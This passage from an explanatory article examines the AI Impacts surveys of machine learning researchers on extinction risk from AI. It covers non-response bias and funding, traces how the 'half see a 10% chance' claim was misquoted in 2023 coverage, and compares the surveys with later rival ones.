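Correcting these large gaps would probably not make the field look much less worried. People in industry and academia gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave it at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but were only about a tenth of the sample. People who had studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction, so including more of them would make the results slightly more worrying.

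If the same patterns held in 2022, they would have little effect on the 48% figure. But this kind of comparison can't detect the bias that critics have in mind. Two professors of the same age, sex, region and citation count may disagree completely about AI risk, and if only the worried one answers, the sample still looks representative.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by different organisers, which offers a partial check. Of its respondents, who had all published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Loyalty to AI Impacts or MIRI can't explain that result, but only 327 of about 6,300 people took part, so the scope for non-response bias was even greater.

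### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

Grace's strongest reply concerns respondents who had no strong views to express. At the end of the survey, respondents said how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had discussed the subject a few times at most, so worry about AI is very unlikely to be why they took part. In 2023, this group's median answer on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

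Only 10.3% said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal", which Grace uses as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would only lower the 2023 figure from 38% to 31%, so they can't account for most of it.

This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the field, because it doesn't account for sceptics who did not answer. A researcher who has thought hard about extinction from AI and decided the idea is nonsense belongs in neither the low-interest group nor the AI safety community. Even if many such researchers refused to take part, the low-interest group's median would not change.

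In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part, and two of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One of their concerns was that long-term risks were drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace says that a tiny informal poll like this might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents had such motives, although she thinks that unlikely. If 10% of the people who never responded in 2022 were sceptics of this sort, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the 48% would fall only to 44%.

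The low-interest group had thought less about the question, so their opinions are less likely to have influenced whether they took part, but their answers are also worth less as expert judgement. Someone who writes 5% but can't remember ever considering the subject may mean only that the outcome sounds possible. Christiano considered this a much larger complication than non-response. He believed the typical researcher had not thought seriously about AI's impacts but had an intuition that various bad outcomes were plausible.

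Grace and colleagues report that 34% of the low-interest group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but the table containing this figure probably has a mistake. The same table gives the doubtful figure of 71% for people who had thought a lot. Together, those percentages would account for about 1,000 people, when only about 1,030 in the entire survey gave 10% or more. That would leave almost nobody who did so among the roughly 900 respondents who had thought a moderate amount.

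All these figures come from 2023. The 2022 questionnaire asked the same question about prior thought, so anyone with the 2022 data could repeat the test. If the low-interest group made up the same share of people who finished the survey as in 2023, it would have about 125 people, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine points. That sample would be large enough to show whether the 48% depended heavily on people with a strong interest in the subject, but too small to detect a small difference.

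### Funding

Some critics suspect that the organisers wanted results that would please their funders. The journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and both support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then create that bias to satisfy a donor.

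AI Impacts acknowledges that the FTX Future Fund, the expected funder of the 2022 survey, encouraged the project but never paid for it. The team still expected the money while it was running the survey, so the missing payment does little to rule out the funder's influence. Stronger reasons to doubt that influence are that most of the questions dated from 2016, which left little room to adjust them for a new donor, and that outsiders can check the analysis using the public data. Funders might still have affected which new questions the team added, or which organisations could afford to run a survey.

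## How the 10% finding was quoted

In the spring of 2023, newspapers and campaigners repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey on its results page. Nine date from 2023, and the *New York Times* published five of the ten.

### Two results behind one claim

The 10% claim can come from either of two results. On the outcome question, 48% of 559 people gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run impact of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On the loss-of-control question, the median answer from 162 people was 10%, so about half gave 10% or more.

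The results of the outcome question and the loss-of-control question can both be shortened to "half" and "10%", but the questions concern different events. Only the outcome question assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, and only the loss-of-control question specified a cause. The general extinction question can't be the source of the 10% figure, since its median was 5%.

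The wording of a quotation usually shows which result the writer used. "Extremely bad" comes from the outcome question, and "disempowerment" comes from the extinction questions. A writer who mentions only "half of AI researchers" and "human extinction" could have used either result.

### Four versions from 2023

The best-known version appeared in the *New York Times* on 24 March 2023, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), which argued for slowing the release of powerful AI systems. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. The columnist Ezra Klein had quoted the survey in the same newspaper twelve days earlier, in *This Changes Everything* (2023). Sigal Samuel cited it in Vox, in *The case for slowing down AI* (2023). A leading article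 in The Economist cited it on 22 April, alongside a longer science report, *How generative models could go wrong* (2023).

| | Who was asked | Number of answers | Event | Condition or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 559 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI will exist |
| Loss-of-control question | The same | 162 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI |
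| Harari and colleagues | "Top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" | "Over 700" | As in the loss-of-control question | "From future A.I. systems" |
| Klein | "A.I. experts" | Not given | As in the loss-of-control question | As in the loss-of-control question |
| Samuel | Machine learning researchers | Not given | As in the outcome question | None |
| The Economist, leading article | AI researchers | Not given | As in the outcome question | None |

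Harari and colleagues kept the event and the 10% threshold but changed the rest. More than 700 people took the survey, but only 162 answered this question. A reader of their version would conclude that over 350 people had given at least a 10% chance, when about 81 had. The result would also look more precise than it is, because the margin of error on a share of one half would be under four percentage points with 700 answers but is nearly eight with 162.

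AI Impacts may have contributed to this mistake. Its results page gives the total of 738 responses and mentions that "a subset of participants" got the extinction questions, but does not give the size of that subset. Readers had to work it out from the public data.

The description of the respondents was also wrong. They were invited because they had published at one of two conferences, and some were students. Perhaps few worked for the leading companies, since 82% of respondents to the 2016 survey were in academia.

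The essay also dropped the words about human inability to control AI. Its broader phrase is closer to the general extinction question, which had the lower median. The omission probably made little difference to the share, because about half of respondents gave at least 10% on each question in 2023.

The essay opens with a comparison in which half of the engineers who built an aeroplane tell a passenger that it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. A flight is over within hours, but the survey question had no deadline, and some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but are disempowered. The engineers also know a finished aircraft, while the respondents were judging systems that nobody had built.

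Klein was more careful, and he printed the loss-of-control question in full and correctly gave the median as 10%. He didn't mention the number of answers, or the 5% median from the general extinction question, which would have shown readers that the figure depended on the wording. He also asked whether readers would work on a technology they thought had a 10% chance of "wiping out humanity". His question leaves out disempowerment and treats the median as everyone's view, although close to half of the group had given less than 10%.

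Samuel quoted the worst category in the outcome question exactly and described the respondents correctly. However, she introduced the figure as evidence about whether AI could "one day destroy humanity", so readers would probably think the category meant only human extinction, which the questionnaire gave as an example.

The most complete account was the leading article in The Economist, which added that 25% of respondents had put the risk at 0% and that the median was 5%. The science report in the same issue gave only the median. The alarming 10% figure and the fairly modest 5% figure were both correct summaries of the same answers. The science report also referred to support for "much more" funding for safety research, but the survey had asked about priority.

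Both Samuel and The Economist wrote about the impact of AI in general and left out the assumption that HLMI will exist. In the months after ChatGPT's release, readers could easily have taken "AI" to mean chatbots. Leaving out the assumption also turned a conditional probability into an unconditional one, which overstates the risk seen by anyone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive.

### Shorter versions

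The claim lost more detail as others repeated it. Harris's website still mentioned people's inability to control AI but reduced the event to human extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark also dropped the cause, writing in Time only that half of researchers put the risk of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more. Both versions appear in the journalist Mathias Sundin's fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Warp News, May 2023). On Twitter, Harris shortened the event to "EVERYONE DIES", next to a picture of a crashed plane.

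Other publications quoted the essay instead of the survey. Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, quoted the essay's sentence about extinction and credited it to a survey of 700 academics and researchers.

NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, made a different mistake with the outcome question. It reported that 14% of participants expected an extremely bad outcome and that 31% thought AI would make the world markedly worse. Those figures are average probabilities, not shares of people. If ten people each gave an extremely bad outcome a 14% chance, the average would be 14%, but none of them would expect it to happen.

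### Complaints about the reporting

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check of the claim in the spring of 2023 and noted that only 81 people had given a probability of 10% or more. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, cited the fact-check in late April in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She was responding to a talk in which Harris and Raskin mentioned the survey three times. She called it "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers, and wanted the *New York Times* and *Time* to publish corrections. A copy of the *New York Times* essay printed on 30 April still had the original wording.

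The figure of 81 was probably calculated as half of 162, not counted. If the two middle answers were both exactly 10%, at least 82 people gave 10% or more. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the critics also relied on the published median.

Weiss-Blatt was right that authors at two machine learning conferences are not the whole field. The survey can support a claim about "machine learning researchers who publish at leading conferences", but researchers in robotics or AI ethics may think differently. She made a small mistake when she called the people contacted "attendees". They were authors, many of whom don't attend, and the attendees include many people without a paper.

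Sundin also complained that Harris, Tegmark and Harari had chosen the extinction question with the higher median, ignoring the one with a median of 5%, and had ignored the hopeful results. On the outcome question, 110 people (20%) gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with 50 people (9%) for an extremely bad one. Sundin suggested that a headline about AI leading to paradise would be just as justified.

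The complaint about the choice of question is fair, because a reader who saw both medians would have trusted either one less. The complaint about good outcomes is weaker. A passenger would find a 10% chance of a plane crash important without knowing how pleasant the destination is, though both matter when deciding whether to go.

### Objections to the survey itself

Sundin also dismissed the loss-of-control result because it had a "response rate of 4 percent", which he got by dividing 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted. This is a mistake because AI Impacts showed the question to only some respondents, so most of the people in his calculation never had the chance to answer it. A fairer figure is 13%, the share of people contacted who finished the survey.

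AI Impacts replied to complaints of this kind in its 2025 FAQ, saying that because it assigns questions at random, the answers are an unbiased sample of what all the respondents would have said. It also said that nearly everyone answered some version of the extinction question, but this is true only of the 2023 survey. In 2022, 311 of the 738 respondents answered either version.

Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the 162 respondents and the others who reached that point in the survey, but it doesn't remove sampling error. The margin of error is nearly eight points, so the share of similar researchers who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. "Half" is a reasonable summary of that range, but concluding that a majority held the view would be risky. Random assignment also doesn't correct for any bias caused by the 83% of people contacted who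 never took part.

The 2022 median was criticized for coming from only 81 people, but it was not a fluke of the small sample. In the 2023 survey, 661 people answered the same question, and the median was again 10%.

Other objections do not depend on how many people answered. Weiss-Blatt called the phrase "disempowerment of the human species" vague and criticised the question for having no time limit. She also objected to the survey's funding and lack of peer review. A journal has since published a paper on the 2023 survey that includes some 2022 results for comparison. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version of the question with a 100-year limit but kept the vague phrase.

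After the 2023 survey, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers AI Impacts had invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume HLMI will be built, and argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

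This objection applies to the 48% figure but not to the loss-of-control result, because that question made no such assumption. It is also too strong, since respondents to the outcome question could give the worst category a probability of zero, and a quarter of them did. The bigger problem was that newspaper writers left the assumption out.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions mention extinction without specifying how it would happen. People can estimate a probability without naming a mechanism, as they do when they guess their chance of dying before 70. But two researchers who both answer 10% may be thinking of different events, so they may disagree about what to prevent.

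Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Widely cited authors did take part less often in 2023, but their answers about extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's.

Dietterich's main objection is that respondents probably don't do a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Grace largely accepts this, and describes the answers as rough estimates that are a reason for closer study more than for action on the exact figures. She still defends the survey because it disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments have to act on someone's guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better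 than those of whoever is in charge.

The first of these arguments requires little data, since 81 researchers are plenty to disprove the idea that nobody is worried. They are poor evidence that the actual risk is 10%, though, and the comparison with an aeroplane works only if the engineers know how likely it is to crash. Much of the disagreement over the survey arises because people use the same number both to show that researchers are worried and to estimate the risk.

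### Accurate wordings

The 48% from the outcome question can be stated like this:

A 2022 survey asked researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML about the long-run impact on humanity if machines ever do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 559 who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the impact would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

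For the median from the loss-of-control question, an accurate sentence would be:

A 2022 survey of researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML asked a randomly chosen group of 162 how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%.

A writer with more room could add to the first sentence that 25% of respondents answered zero, and to the second that another random group, asked about AI in general, gave a median answer of 5%.

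### Use after 2023

The headlines changed when the 2023 results came out in January 2024. According to Scientific American, most were variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. This was more cautious than "half see at least 10%", but it again described the outcome only as extinction.

For the outcome question, the 2023 share of 38% should have replaced the 48% as the latest figure. Grace and colleagues reported in their October 2025 journal paper that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. "Half" is therefore still defensible for loss of control, but too high for the outcome question.

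The older figure remained in use, however. On the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* begins with the 48%. It quotes the event correctly and gives the survey's year, but it omits the assumption about HLMI and attributes the result to "738 attendees" of the two conferences. Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the survey is worthless, had also called the researchers attendees.

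People who doubted the claim gained a rival survey in 2025. A team at University College London had surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. The team also asked what worried respondents most, and presented the answers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as evidence that most were not worried about extinction. Only 3% named existential risk, according to the blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

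The 3% and the 48% come from different questions, so they don't conflict. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts also points out that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

Public debate about extinction picked up again in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of it within the next decade at over 10%. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed his estimate alongside those of famous people, including 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. A companion article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), added 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and noted that some people use "doom"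 to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The survey's questions were ambiguous in the same way, but its respondents were not selected for being famous or outspoken. A list of well-known people's estimates can't show how common those views are among researchers.
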